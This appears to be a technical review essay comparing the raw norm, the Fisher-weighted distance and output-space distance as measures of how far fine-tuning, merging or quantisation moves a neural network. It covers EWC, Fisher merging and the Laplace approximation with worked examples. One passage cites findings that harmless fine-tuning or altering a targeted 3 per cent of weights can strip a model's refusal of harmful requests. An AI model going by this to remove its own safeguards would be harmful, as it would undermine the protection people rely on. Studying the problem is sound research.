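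The derivation also assumes that the Fisher approximates the Hessian well, but many implementations use the empirical Fisher instead. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, points out that this version gives almost no weight to old examples that the model fits well, although later training can still make the model forget them. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the empirical Fisher for that example with respect to the model's logit is $0.01^2=0.0001$, while the Fisher is $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, or 99 times as large. At a probability of 0.6, the ratio is only 1.5. A larger $\lambda$ multiplies both examples' weights by the same factor, so it cannot correct the imbalance.

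### Tests on digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, a sequence of tasks made from one collection of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image with its own fixed random permutation, so the tasks are equally difficult but need different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, with 20 passes through each. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task fell steeply once training on the second began. An L2 penalty towards the old weights prevented much of this drop, but it also stopped the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones.

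This experiment compares the weighted distance with the raw norm directly, and the result favours weighting. It is less decisive than it looks because changing the strength of any penalty trades old performance for new. A weaker L2 penalty would have allowed more learning and more forgetting. Showing that no L2 penalty does as well would require the whole trade-off for both methods, but the paper plots a single L2 curve for each task and doesn't list the strength of either penalty among its settings. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compared EWC, L2 and plain training on permuted and rotated digits. They confirm that EWC forgets much less than plain training but learns new tasks slightly less well.

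Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly disables units during training, on a longer sequence of permuted tasks. They tried 50 combinations of settings in each experiment and reported the best result. Error grew only modestly with EWC as tasks accumulated, while dropout did not scale to more tasks.

They also measured how far two tasks rely on the same weights. They scaled both Fisher matrices to have the same trace, then computed an overlap that is 1 if the matrices are proportional and 0 if the tasks use entirely separate weights. When two tasks differed only in an 8-by-8 patch of shuffled pixels, the overlap was high throughout the network. When the patch was 26 by 26, nearly the whole image, the overlap dropped in the early layers but stayed high near the output, where both tasks still had to produce the same ten labels. This pattern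 makes sense given how the tasks differed, which is some evidence that the diagonal Fisher entries reflect how much a task relies on each weight.

The second set of experiments used Atari video games and a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each possible action from the pixels on the screen. Each experiment drew ten games from a pool of 19 on which a separate network could reach human level, and presented them in random order with returns to earlier games. Each game was scored from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, for a maximum total of 10. Kirkpatrick and colleagues averaged over ten sets of games with four random seeds each. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the agent never managed to play more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it did not reach the combined score of ten separate networks. No agent used an L2 penalty, so the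 result shows that protecting old weights helps, but not that the protection has to be weighted.

The journal version of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) adds an analytically solvable case, in which a linear network with 1,000 weights memorises random patterns one after another. Until the network is nearly full, the strength of the first memory decays at almost the same rate with and without EWC. After that it decays exponentially under gradient descent but only as a power law under EWC, which retains more memories around capacity. Far beyond capacity, EWC retains fewer memories than gradient descent because its weights can only become stiffer. The Fisher diagonal grows with the number of patterns seen, at the same rate for every weight because the patterns are random, so the weighted distance is just a multiple of the squared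 raw norm. The benefit of EWC in this case comes from slowing all learning over time, which may also explain part of its benefit elsewhere.

### Noise in the directions judged unimportant

The most informative experiment for the question of distance is a check that Kirkpatrick and colleagues made on their own Fisher estimates. They trained an agent on a single game, added random noise to its weights, and recorded its score over ten full episodes, with fresh noise at every time step. They repeated this for a range of noise magnitudes and for three kinds of Gaussian noise:

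- uniform noise, which disturbs all weights equally;
- inverse-Fisher noise, with covariance $(F+\epsilon I)^{-1}$ for a small constant $\epsilon$, which disturbs a weight more if its Fisher value is lower, much as EWC permits;
- null-space noise, confined to directions in which the Fisher predicts no change in the outputs at all.

The types of noise are compared at equal magnitude, so the raw norm gives no reason to expect one to do more damage than another. Based on the Fisher, however, inverse-Fisher noise should do less damage than uniform noise, and null-space noise should do none.

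The first prediction held for every game they tried: the agent always tolerated inverse-Fisher noise better than uniform noise. That is good evidence that even the diagonal ranks directions usefully. The second prediction failed. Null-space noise lowered the score just as much as inverse-Fisher noise did, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that the method is overconfident about some parameters being unimportant. (They also describe this as underestimating the uncertainty of the parameters. In terms of the Gaussian approximation it seems to be the reverse, because a Fisher value of zero stands for unlimited uncertainty about a weight, and these weights evidently had to stay within some range.)

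The two kinds of noise did equal damage, which is perhaps unsurprising, since inverse-Fisher noise falls mostly on the same weights as null-space noise if many Fisher values are far below $\epsilon$. It is more surprising that noise in those weights did any damage.

The length of the step and the data are likelier explanations than the diagonal approximation. The entries of a Fisher matrix satisfy $|F_{ij}|\le\sqrt{F_{ii}F_{jj}}$, so a parameter whose diagonal entry is exactly zero has no interactions for the approximation to discard. A parameter with a very small diagonal entry can still have sizeable interactions if a few other diagonal entries are large. Suppose a rectifier unit received a negative input, and so output zero, on every screen used to estimate the Fisher. The weights feeding that unit then have zero gradient and zero estimated importance, but they matter once enough noise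 or a new screen switches the unit on. In the ten-game experiments, each Fisher estimate used 100 batches of 32 experiences, so some situations in a game were probably missing.

A low weighted distance is therefore less trustworthy than a high one. The change may have been harmless, or it may have been in directions about which the estimate has little information. Adding a small multiple of the squared raw norm, as damping does in optimisation, would at least prevent a large change from having a weighted distance of zero.

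### One penalty per task

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a second penalty, anchored at the weights reached after task B, and keep the first one anchored at $\theta_A$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objects that this counts task A twice. The weights $\theta_B$ already reflect task A, because the network reached them while paying the first penalty. Applying the Laplace approximation again after task B gives a single penalty, centred on $\theta_B$, with the importances added together:

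$$\tfrac12\sum_i\left(\lambda_A F_{A,i}+\lambda_B F_{B,i}\right)(\theta_i-\theta_{B,i})^2$$

A one-parameter example shows the difference. Let task A have the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and task B the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, so both Fisher values are 1. Training on A ends at 0. Training on B with the EWC penalty then ends at 0.5, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. Now suppose a third task does not depend on this parameter, so the parameter should not move. Huszár's single penalty is smallest at 0.5 and leaves it there. The two separate penalties add up to $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(\theta-0.5)^2$, which is smallest at 0.25. The parameter therefore moves back towards task A, to the value it would have if A's loss were weighted three times as heavily as B's.

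Huszár adds that raising the strength for later tasks can partly cancel this bias. In the example, making the second penalty four times as strong as the first moves the minimum to 0.4, and the minimum approaches 0.5 only as the first penalty becomes negligible relative to the second. He warns that researchers who choose the strengths automatically may never see the bias in their experiments. His version stores only one set of weights and one running sum of Fisher values, however many tasks there have been.

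Huszár (2018) made the same objection in *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, though he called the method "remarkably effective". Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) answered in *Reply to Huszár* that the penalty is "empirically valid". The two positions are compatible, because a penalty can prevent forgetting in experiments without being the one the derivation yields, particularly if its strength can be tuned to compensate.

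Because $\lambda$ can be tuned, EWC's success is evidence about the relative importance of parameters but not about whether $Q/2$ gives the right KL divergence. If both losses are averages over equally many examples, the Bayesian derivation gives $\lambda=1$. For Atari, Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by a hyperparameter search, and their settings list 400. The comparison is loose because the loss in Q-learning is not a negative log-probability, but a factor that large shows how little the method depends on the absolute scale of the Fisher. An estimate that was too small everywhere by a factor of 400 would work equally well after tuning. A researcher who reports $Q$ as a measure of weight change has no $\lambda$ to tune, so the scale must be right for the number to be meaningful on its own.

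### Merging as the smallest summed distance

Fisher merging starts from several finished models with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ and looks for one set of weights close to all of them. If closeness means the Fisher-weighted distance, with each model supplying its own Fisher matrix, the quantity to minimise is

$$C(\theta)=\sum_{m=1}^M \frac{\lambda_m}{2}\,(\theta-\theta_m)^\top F_m\,(\theta-\theta_m)$$

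where $\lambda_m$ sets how much model $m$ counts. Setting the gradient to zero gives $\sum_m\lambda_m F_m(\theta-\theta_m)=0$, and therefore

$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_m\lambda_m F_m\Big)^{-1}\sum_m\lambda_m F_m\,\theta_m$$

With diagonal matrices, each merged parameter $j$ is a weighted average of the models' values:

$$\theta^{*(j)} = \frac{\sum_m\lambda_m F_m^{(j)}\,\theta_m^{(j)}}{\sum_m\lambda_m F_m^{(j)}}$$

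When every $F_m$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the plain average. In *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, Matena and Raffel (2021) derive the formula using the same Laplace approximation as EWC. They treat each model as a Gaussian with mean $\theta_m$ and inverse covariance $F_m$, and choose the weights that maximize the product of the Gaussian densities.

Suppose two models each have one parameter, with values 0 and 1 and Fisher values 9 and 1. With equal $\lambda$, Fisher merging gives $(9\times0+1\times1)/10=0.1$. Leaving out the common factor $\lambda$, the summed penalty at this value is $\tfrac12\times9\times0.1^2+\tfrac12\times1\times0.9^2=0.45$. At the plain average, 0.5, it is $\tfrac12\times9\times0.5^2+\tfrac12\times1\times0.5^2=1.25$. Nearly all of that comes from the first model, whose outputs are more sensitive to the parameter.

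Strictly, the Gaussian for each model should also include its number of training examples, as in the EWC derivation. This would be a problem for Matena and Raffel's main pair of tasks, MNLI and RTE, which both ask whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI has 392,702 training examples and RTE has 2,490, so counting examples would make the MNLI model about 158 times as influential, even though the purpose of the merge is to do well on RTE. So $\lambda_m$ is again a free setting, which Matena and Raffel chose by trying 50 values and keeping the one that performed best on validation data.

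Their Fisher estimates use only the diagonal, with labels drawn from the model's own distribution rather than the dataset. (K-FAC versions of EWC and Fisher merging keep some of the interactions within a layer.) If all the models have a Fisher value near zero for a parameter, the formula divides almost zero by almost zero, so they fall back on the value in one chosen model. They found that the choice of fallback hardly mattered. The candidate values all come from fine-tunes of the same starting weights and are probably close together, whereas the Atari noise could be as large as the experimenters liked, so this finding need not contradict the null-space check.

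### What weighting gained over plain averaging

Matena and Raffel first merged five fine-tuned copies of the 2018 language model BERT on each of three tasks. Fisher merging was significantly more accurate than plain averaging on all three, and about as good as averaging the five models' predictions, which takes five times as much compute to run. All five copies had equal $\lambda$, so the result did not depend on tuned coefficients.

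In the test most relevant to forgetting, they merged an image classifier trained on ImageNet with versions fine-tuned on five other image collections. Varying $\lambda$ between the original and the fine-tuned model trades accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on the new images. Fisher merging gave a better trade-off over the whole range. The L2 experiment on digits lacked this kind of comparison. At the $\lambda$ that was best for the new images, Fisher merging's ImageNet accuracy was about 1 per cent higher than plain averaging's.

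The gains are smaller and less consistent elsewhere. Matena and Raffel started with a BERT model that had 63.7 per cent accuracy on RTE and tried to improve it by merging it with models trained on other tasks.

| Task of the other model | Fisher merging | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| SST-2 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| MRPC | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| STS-B | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| QQP | 65.8 | 65.1 |
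| MNLI | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| QNLI | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Merging with the MNLI model added 8.5 points, and weighting added one more. Weighting raised the score in four of the seven rows and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 0.2 points. The standard deviations across runs, 4 to 5 points for MNLI, are much larger than any of these effects of weighting. On the other target tasks, weighted and unweighted merging differ by less than half a point.

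In a further experiment, Matena and Raffel merged models for three scientific text tasks with models given extra pretraining in the same field. Fisher merging scored 83.1, 73.2 and 81.3, and plain averaging scored 82.8, 72.5 and 81.7. Fisher merging was ahead on the first two tasks and behind on the third, but every gap was smaller than its standard deviation over five trials. For this experiment, they chose the best of 75 merging coefficients using the test examples. That inflates both methods' scores, and the tuning may also let plain averaging make up for some of its lack of weighting.

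Estimating the Fisher information takes most of the compute in Fisher merging. Matena and Raffel calculate that fine-tuning on RTE takes 275 times as much compute as plain averaging, but only about 6 times as much as Fisher merging. Estimating the Fisher from 256 examples per task gave 72.7 per cent on RTE, compared with 73.4 with all the data and 72.2 for plain averaging, so the small sample kept a little under half of the gain. Some users avoid this computation by reusing the running averages of squared gradients that Adam stores during training.

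The formula may explain the modest gains. If all the models have the same Fisher matrix $F$, it cancels, and $\theta^*$ is the plain average however uneven the eigenvalues of $F$ are. With diagonal matrices, the merging proportions for each parameter depend only on the ratio of its Fisher values across models, so values of 900 and 100 give the same result as 0.0009 and 0.0001. Fine-tunes of one checkpoint probably have similar Fisher values for the same parameter, which would keep the merge close to a plain average. The results of diagonal merging are therefore weak evidence for or against a distance such as $Q$, whose value depends on comparing different parameters within one model, and EWC is a better test of that comparison.

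### Fisher merging as a Fréchet average

*Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* (da Silva, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) interprets Fisher merging as a tractable approximation to the Fréchet average under the Fisher-Rao distance. A Fréchet average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to a given set of points, and with ordinary straight-line distance it is the mean. The Fisher-Rao distance between two models is the length of the shortest path between them, where the Fisher matrix at each point on the path determines the length of the next small step. The approximation replaces the curved path with a straight line and holds the Fisher matrix fixed at its value in each original model. Each squared distance then becomes a Fisher-weighted distance $Q$, and the minimiser is $\theta^*$.

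The approximation loses the invariance of the exact distance. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Fisher merging depends on how each model is parametrised, because it still averages the weights along straight lines. In the earlier example, a network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and it returns its input unchanged with weights of either $(1,1)$ or $(10,\ 0.1)$. For squared error and inputs with an average square of 1, the diagonal Fisher values are $b^2$ and $a^2$, and Fisher merging of the two versions gives about $(1.09,\ 0.11)$. The merged network multiplies its input by 0.12. Merging with the full Fisher matrix gives 0.33 and plain averaging gives 3.0, so none of the three methods recovers the function both models compute.

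Fine-tunes of the same checkpoint rarely differ by such a large rescaling, and Matena and Raffel limit their method to models with a common starting point. The problem is more serious for low-rank adapters (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that stores each weight change as a product of two thin matrices. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so averaging the factors can give different results for identical updates. For these adapters, da Silva and colleagues use a distance that depends only on the product.

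Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, also define merging as a Fréchet average, but use the expected Hessian of each task's loss in place of the Fisher. They propose predicting when curvature helps from how much it differs between tasks, which fits the cancellation described above. They also criticise diagonal matrices because they give every task the same axes, so merging can only rescale parameters. Their own method works in a small subspace built from the largest components of each model's weight change, where they can compute the curvature, including interactions between directions. On image classifiers fine-tuned for eight tasks, it beat a method that uses a similar subspace with the same number of dimensions but treats all directions equally, at all three model sizes. Among recent comparisons, this comes closest to testing curvature weighting on its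 own, although their method can also use curvature to select the subspace.

The gains in Wang, Ye and Yin (2026), *Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher-Rao Manifold*, are larger but provide weaker evidence for Fisher weighting. Merging two language models from the Qwen2.5 family gave an average of 0.597 over five benchmarks, compared with 0.577 for plain averaging. With five models, the scores were 0.610 and 0.542. Exact Fisher-Rao paths are intractable at this size, so Wang and colleagues approximate them by scaling each block of weights to unit length, averaging the directions on a sphere and restoring a typical length. This needs no gradients or data, and it mainly prevents the shrinkage caused by averaging vectors that point in different directions. They do not compare their method with Fisher merging. They mention that diagonal or K-FAC Fisher estimates could be added to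 the procedure, and running it with and without them would show how much of the gain, if any, comes from weighting by importance.

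## The case for keeping the plain norm

EWC and Fisher merging require estimating a Fisher matrix, and the estimate can be wrong. The raw norm needs only the two checkpoints, so it avoids this source of error.

In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, Lu and Ni (2026) give an idea of how much error the Fisher estimate can add. They used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to predict the KL divergence caused by quantisation, which changes each weight slightly by storing it in fewer bits, and then measured the actual divergence. For Qwen3-8B with 32-bit gradients, the prediction was 14 to 18 per cent too high on one set of sampled texts and 72 to 79 per cent too high on another. With gradients in bf16, a common 16-bit format, the prediction on the second set was 3.4 to 4.5 times the measured value, because rounding errors in a few texts grew enormously during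 backpropagation.

Predictions that compared options on the same texts were much more accurate. Lu and Ni predicted that switching to random rounding would multiply the divergence by 2.28, and the measured factor was 2.25. A researcher who ranks several fine-tunes with one Fisher estimate therefore avoids most of this error, but someone who compares Fisher-weighted distances from two papers does not, and the raw norm has an advantage there.

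### A smaller norm as a sign of less forgetting

Researchers still use the norm as evidence about forgetting. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, propose a fine-tuning method that adapts the training answers to the model's own style and penalises divergence from the original model's outputs. On SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, the method moved the weights by a mean relative distance of 0.0458, compared with 0.0524 for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers take the smaller distance as a sign of less forgetting, though they add that distance isn't the only factor.

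The benchmarks also show less forgetting with RAFT than with ordinary fine-tuning. Averaged over five subject areas, the RAFT models scored 66.8 on a test of general question answering and 31.4 on a test of following instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 61.5 and 24.9, and the original model had 68.0 and 31.2. But this is one comparison between two methods on one model. The penalty on output divergence may also have reduced both the distance and the forgetting, in which case the smaller distance would not explain why the models forgot less.

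The gap in distance is small enough that a difference in direction could cancel it. The Fisher-weighted distance $Q$ is the squared norm times the alignment ratio $R$ times the average diagonal entry of $F$. If the norms of the two whole weight changes differ in the same proportion as the mean distances, the squared norm is 24 per cent smaller for RAFT. An $R$ only 31 per cent higher for RAFT would cancel that difference.

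More generally, the norm can be trusted to rank weight changes to the same model in the same order as $Q$ whenever $R$ is about the same for all of them, even if $R$ isn't 1.

Norms can be compared across papers only if the papers compute them the same way. The distance of 0.0458 is about ten times the relative change of 0.0044 in *Altair-Nidhogg*, but the first is a mean over parts of a network and the second is a single ratio for all the weights.

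### Changes in random directions

The alignment ratio is nearly constant if weight changes point in random directions. Write a change of length $\eta$ as $\Delta\theta=\eta u$, where $u$ is a unit vector with a uniformly random direction among $n$ parameters. No coordinate is special, so all the $u_i^2$ have the same average, and since they sum to 1 that average is $1/n$. Flipping the sign of one coordinate leaves the distribution unchanged, so $u_iu_j$ averages to zero for $i\ne j$. The expected cost, meaning the predicted KL divergence, is therefore

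$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12 Q\right]=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[u_iu_j]=\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)}{2n}$$

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, as part of a model of harmless fine-tuning that they then reject. Because $\mathrm{tr}(F)/n$ is the same for every change to a given model, the expected squared weighted distance of a random change depends only on its norm, $\eta$. The plain norm and the weighted distance therefore rank random changes identically on average, however uneven the eigenvalues of $F$ are.

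The more uneven the eigenvalues, the more $Q$ varies around its mean from one change to another. For large $n$, the standard deviation of $Q$ divided by its mean is about $\sqrt{2\sum_k\lambda_k^2}\,/\sum_k\lambda_k$. With 1,000 equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, this ratio is 4.5 per cent, so the norm would rank changes wrongly only when their lengths were nearly equal. If a single eigenvalue dominated, the ratio would be about 141 per cent, and the norm would be a poor guide to $Q$ for any one change.

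Suppose a model has $10^9$ parameters and $F$ has eigenvalue 1 in 1,000 important directions and zero in all others, so its trace is 1,000. A random step of length 1 has an average predicted effect of $1000/(2\times10^9)=5\times10^{-7}$. A step of the same length along one of the important directions has a predicted effect of $\tfrac12\times1\times1^2=0.5$, a million times as much, because only about a millionth of the random step's squared length lies in the important directions. The random step would have to be 1,000 times longer to have the same predicted effect.

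### Rounding errors in quantised models

Rounding errors come closer to random directions than most weight changes do, because the error in a weight depends on where it happens to fall between two grid points. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) gives the usual model, in which the error on a fine grid with spacing $s$ is roughly uniform between $-s/2$ and $s/2$, has a mean square of $s^2/12$ and is uncorrelated with the weight. The model is exact only in the limit of a very fine grid, but it is still a good approximation at four bits. The spacing varies between groups of weights, however. The largest weight in a group normally sets the spacing for the whole group, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for all of them.

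Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, relate the size of these errors to the damage. They measure damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Let $t_l$ be the relative error in layer $l$, that is, the Frobenius norm of the change divided by that of the weights (strictly, $t_l^2$ is an average if the rounding is random). For small errors, their theorem gives

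$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{PPL}(\hat W)]\approx \mathrm{PPL}(W)+\sum_l\alpha_l\,t_l^2$$

where the constant $\alpha_l$ depends on the layer but not on the method of quantisation. The proof starts from the Hessian term at a minimum of the perplexity. It assumes that the Hessian has no interactions between layers and that its block for layer $l$ is close to $(z_l/\|W_l\|^2)\,I$ for some number $z_l$. Each layer then contributes $\tfrac12z_lt_l^2$, so $\alpha_l=z_l/2$.

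Taken literally, the assumption means that all directions within a layer matter equally, which is hard to reconcile with the measured spectra. Malinovskii and colleagues checked it by plotting parts of the Hessian of OPT-125M, a small language model, and the diagonal stood out clearly. But small entries off the diagonal can add up. Suppose the Hessian for one of that model's attention matrices, which has 589,824 weights, had ones on the diagonal and 0.001 everywhere else. It would look diagonal in a plot but have one eigenvalue of about 591 and all the others near 1.

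The theorem can work without this assumption if the errors are random. The random-direction formula then applies to each layer separately, errors in different layers don't interact on average, and $\alpha_l$ depends only on the trace of the layer's block. Malinovskii and colleagues' method for estimating $\alpha_l$ supports this explanation. They change one layer at a time in a random direction by adding Gaussian noise, and fit the rise in perplexity at 15 noise levels. Above 3 bits per weight, the constants fitted this way closely predicted the damage from real rounding in Llama 3.1 8B. Below that, the errors were too large for the approximation.

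This is good evidence for the norm within a layer, but not for one norm over the whole model. Quantising every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to about 3.25 bits per weight on two-dimensional grids raised its perplexity from 5.607 to 7.110. Using the constants to vary the bits between layers, at the same average, lowered it to 6.388, removing about half of the increase. The constants needed very little data. The 6.388 figure used divergences measured on random tokens, and fitting the constants on real text from the same source as the test gave 6.359. A norm with one weight per layer may therefore be a sensible compromise for changes of this kind.

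Lu and Ni tested more directly whether the signs of the rounding errors are random. One of their predictions assumes that the signs are unrelated to the gradient. Another keeps all interactions within each weight matrix and would be larger if the errors lined up with the gradient. On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the second prediction was only 1.00 to 1.05 times the first. Both predictions still weight each parameter by its importance, so the result supports random signs but doesn't test the raw norm.

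One matrix in Qwen3-32B at four bits was an exception. Its rounding errors lined up with the gradient, and the second prediction for it was 32 times the first. Rounding only that matrix caused a KL divergence of 196 nats per text, about as much as rounding the whole model. Rounding everything else caused 27 nats. Rounding the matrix randomly removed the alignment. The rounding errors did not look unusual in themselves, so no norm of the change would have revealed the problem.

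### A plain penalty in transfer learning

The plain norm has also held up when the weight changes are not random. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) fine-tuned image classifiers on smaller image datasets and compared two penalties on the distance from the original weights. One is the plain L2 penalty, called L2-SP for "starting point", and the other is the EWC penalty, with the Fisher diagonal estimated on the original training images. The paper also tested ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The table gives each network's accuracy on the new images and the accuracy it lost on its original task, in percentage points.

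| New images | New accuracy, L2-SP | New accuracy, Fisher | Loss, weight decay | Loss, L2-SP | Loss, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 per class | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine expected the Fisher penalty to perform better than L2-SP. They found no significant difference on the new images and recommended L2-SP because it is simpler. They attributed the result to the goal being accuracy on the new task, while the Fisher matrix measures each weight's importance for the old one.

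For forgetting, the last three columns matter more. The Fisher penalty did better than L2-SP in all four rows, by 0.4 to 0.6 points. But replacing weight decay with L2-SP achieved at least 95 per cent of the improvement, so the Fisher weighting added very little to the benefit of staying near the original weights.

Even the Fisher penalty's small advantage is uncertain. Cross-validation set the strength of each penalty, so one may have been effectively stronger than the other, and in three rows the Fisher version was also slightly less accurate on the new images. A slightly stronger plain penalty might have produced the same result. Stanford Dogs offers the clearest comparison, with equal accuracy on the new images and half a point less forgetting under the Fisher penalty. A stricter test would match the norms of the weight changes and vary only the weighting.

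### Why gradient updates differ

Fine-tuning changes the weights by adding up gradients, so the direction of the change is far from random. If the new task produces gradients similar to those on the reference data, the change will lie disproportionately along important directions.

Even a slight overlap with the important directions makes a step's effect much larger than that of a random step. In the model with $10^9$ parameters, suppose that only a thousandth of a unit step's squared length lies in those directions. The step's effect is then $5\times10^{-4}$, a thousand times that of a random step of the same length. If the squared component along each eigenvector were proportional to its eigenvalue, roughly as Meterez and colleagues found for gradients on a model's own training text, the whole step would lie in the important directions and its effect would be 0.5.

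A constant $R$ would still justify using the norm, but different tasks produce different gradients. *MIXSD* found that $R$ tracked forgetting better than the squared norm did, which could hardly happen if $R$ were nearly the same for every fine-tune. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on innocuous instructions could weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests within a few gradient steps. They also cite a pruning experiment in which altering a particular 3 per cent of the weights destroyed this refusal behaviour, while altering a random 3 per cent had almost no effect.

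Springer and colleagues add that a fine-tune can start out at right angles to the important directions and still turn towards them. Their argument treats training as a continuous path that follows the new task's gradient $g$. After a short time $t$,

$$\Delta\theta\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,A\,g$$

where $A$ is the Hessian of the new task's loss. Suppose that there are two parameters, only the first matters for the old behaviour, with Fisher value $\lambda$, and the initial gradient is $(0,1)$. If the off-diagonal entry of $A$ is $a$, the first parameter moves by $at^2/2$, at a predicted cost of $\lambda a^2t^4/8$. The squared norm is about $t^2$ at first. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the squared norm by about 4 and the damage by 16.

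This fourth-power growth holds only early in training and only if the initial gradient has almost no component along important directions. If that component is substantial, the damage grows as $t^2$, as does the squared norm. The norm is then a fair guide to how damage grows early in a training run, even if it is a poor guide to which of two tasks caused more damage.

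## The case for comparing outputs instead of weights

A researcher who has both models can run them on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Whether the weight change aligns with important directions matters only if the researcher has to infer the change in outputs from the change in weights. On this view, a Fisher-weighted distance approximates a change in outputs that the researcher could measure directly.

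The approximation doesn't save much computation either. Computing $Q$ exactly on a set of inputs requires the derivative of the outputs along the weight change for every input, which takes about as much computation as running both models. A diagonal Fisher estimate takes little computation to reuse, but making one requires gradients, and computing a gradient takes more work than running the model.

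### Function-space distance and its estimation

Dhawan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance*, define the distance as an average over inputs:

$$D(\theta_0,\theta_1)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\rho\big(f(x,\theta_0),\,f(x,\theta_1)\big)\right]\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\rho\big(f(x_n,\theta_0),\,f(x_n,\theta_1)\big)$$

Here $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output on input $x$, and $\rho$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The usual choices are squared Euclidean distance for numerical outputs and KL divergence for probabilities. With KL divergence, $D$ and $Q/2$ are approximately equal for small steps.

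For a classifier, the estimate takes one run of each model per input. Suppose the original model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence on that input is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.8)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.2)=0.037$. Averaging these divergences over the reference data gives $D$, without labels or gradients. The only sampling error comes from the choice of inputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, found that a few hundred images usually gave a distance accurate to within a few per cent. Comparing a network before and after one epoch (one pass through the training data) took closer to 1,000.

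A language model assigns probabilities to infinitely many possible texts, so nobody can compute the full divergence between two models. If the reference data are fixed texts, a simple substitute is to compute the exact KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions at each position, then average over all positions.

Comparing models on the texts they would write themselves requires sampling. The obvious estimator generates texts from one model and averages the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give them. Its estimates are noisy and can be negative. If the two classes above were tokens, a single sample from the original model would give 0.118 for the first token and −0.693 for the second, although the true value is 0.037. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) also sample texts, but they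 add up the exact next-token divergence at each position. Their estimator is also right on average, is never negative and never has a higher variance. They tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Both estimators averaged 6.76, but with one sample per prompt the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, so the same precision takes about half as many samples.

Their texts came from the fine-tuned model. Sampling from the original model makes more sense for studying forgetting, because a fine-tuned model may never generate the kind of text it has forgotten.

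*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced a method that needs less computation. It records only the log-probability each model gives to every text in a fixed set. After centring, the squared distance between two models' lists approximates the KL divergence. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 66 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, using 10,000 texts. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.95 for random pairs of the same model type and 2.2 for random pairs of any type. Weight distances have no such common scale, because models with different architectures don't share a weight space.

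### Weights and outputs during training

Benjamin and colleagues tracked both distances while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Early in training, a weight change of a given length altered the outputs a lot. The ratio of function-space distance to raw norm then fell, and it levelled off at about the same time as the test error. For most of training, the two distances between successive epochs were negatively correlated, so the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further.

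The result most relevant to fine-tuning is more favorable to the raw norm. Measured from the initial weights, weight distance and output distance rose together, although the relationship between them changed during training. The ratio of output distance to weight distance would fall if the steps increasingly followed directions that barely affect the outputs, which a Fisher-weighted distance is designed to detect. However, the experiment didn't test any weighted distance.

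Benjamin and colleagues also trained the same network from three random starting points. From the beginning, the weights were far apart, but the three networks' outputs started nearly the same and changed in nearly the same way for the first part of training. A Fisher matrix describes small steps around one network, so it could not have revealed this similarity.

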